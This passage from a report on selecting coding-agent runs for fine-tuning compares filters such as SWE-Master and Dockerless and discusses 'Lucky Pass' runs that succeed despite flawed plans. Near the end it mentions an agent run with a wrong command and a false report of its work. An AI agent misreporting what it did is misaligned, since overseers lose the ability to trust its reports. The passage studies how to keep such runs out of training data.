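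These gains are large, but they do not show that accidental successes caused the difference, because runs with good step scores may also be clearer, shorter or from more useful tasks. Filters that ignore the route have also raised scores. *SWE-Master* (2026) removed coding tasks that every run had passed or every run had failed. A model trained on the remaining successes solved 57.8% of test problems, compared with 54.2% for one trained on randomly chosen successes.

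*Dockerless* (2026) used a different filter, a model that judged coding runs without running their tests. Fine-tuning on the 4,000 runs it ranked highest gave a score of 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for 4,000 random runs and 58.8% for all 16,000. But the filter was meant to find runs worth learning from without test results, so its success is little evidence about whether to reject runs that passed by luck.

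Filtering by route also discards some good runs. In Sahoo and colleagues' collection, removing every Lucky Pass would remove the 15 runs that appeared to use valid but unusual methods. A score that penalises going back to investigate would leave the model with fewer examples of recovery to learn from.

A filter for consequential deviance would instead flag runs in which the agent's plan failed but the task succeeded anyway. The developer could keep the sound steps of a flagged run. In the unaware agent's run, she could keep the health check and the reading of the notes, remove the wrong command and the false report, and let the agent continue from the notes until it succeeds by restarting the right service.
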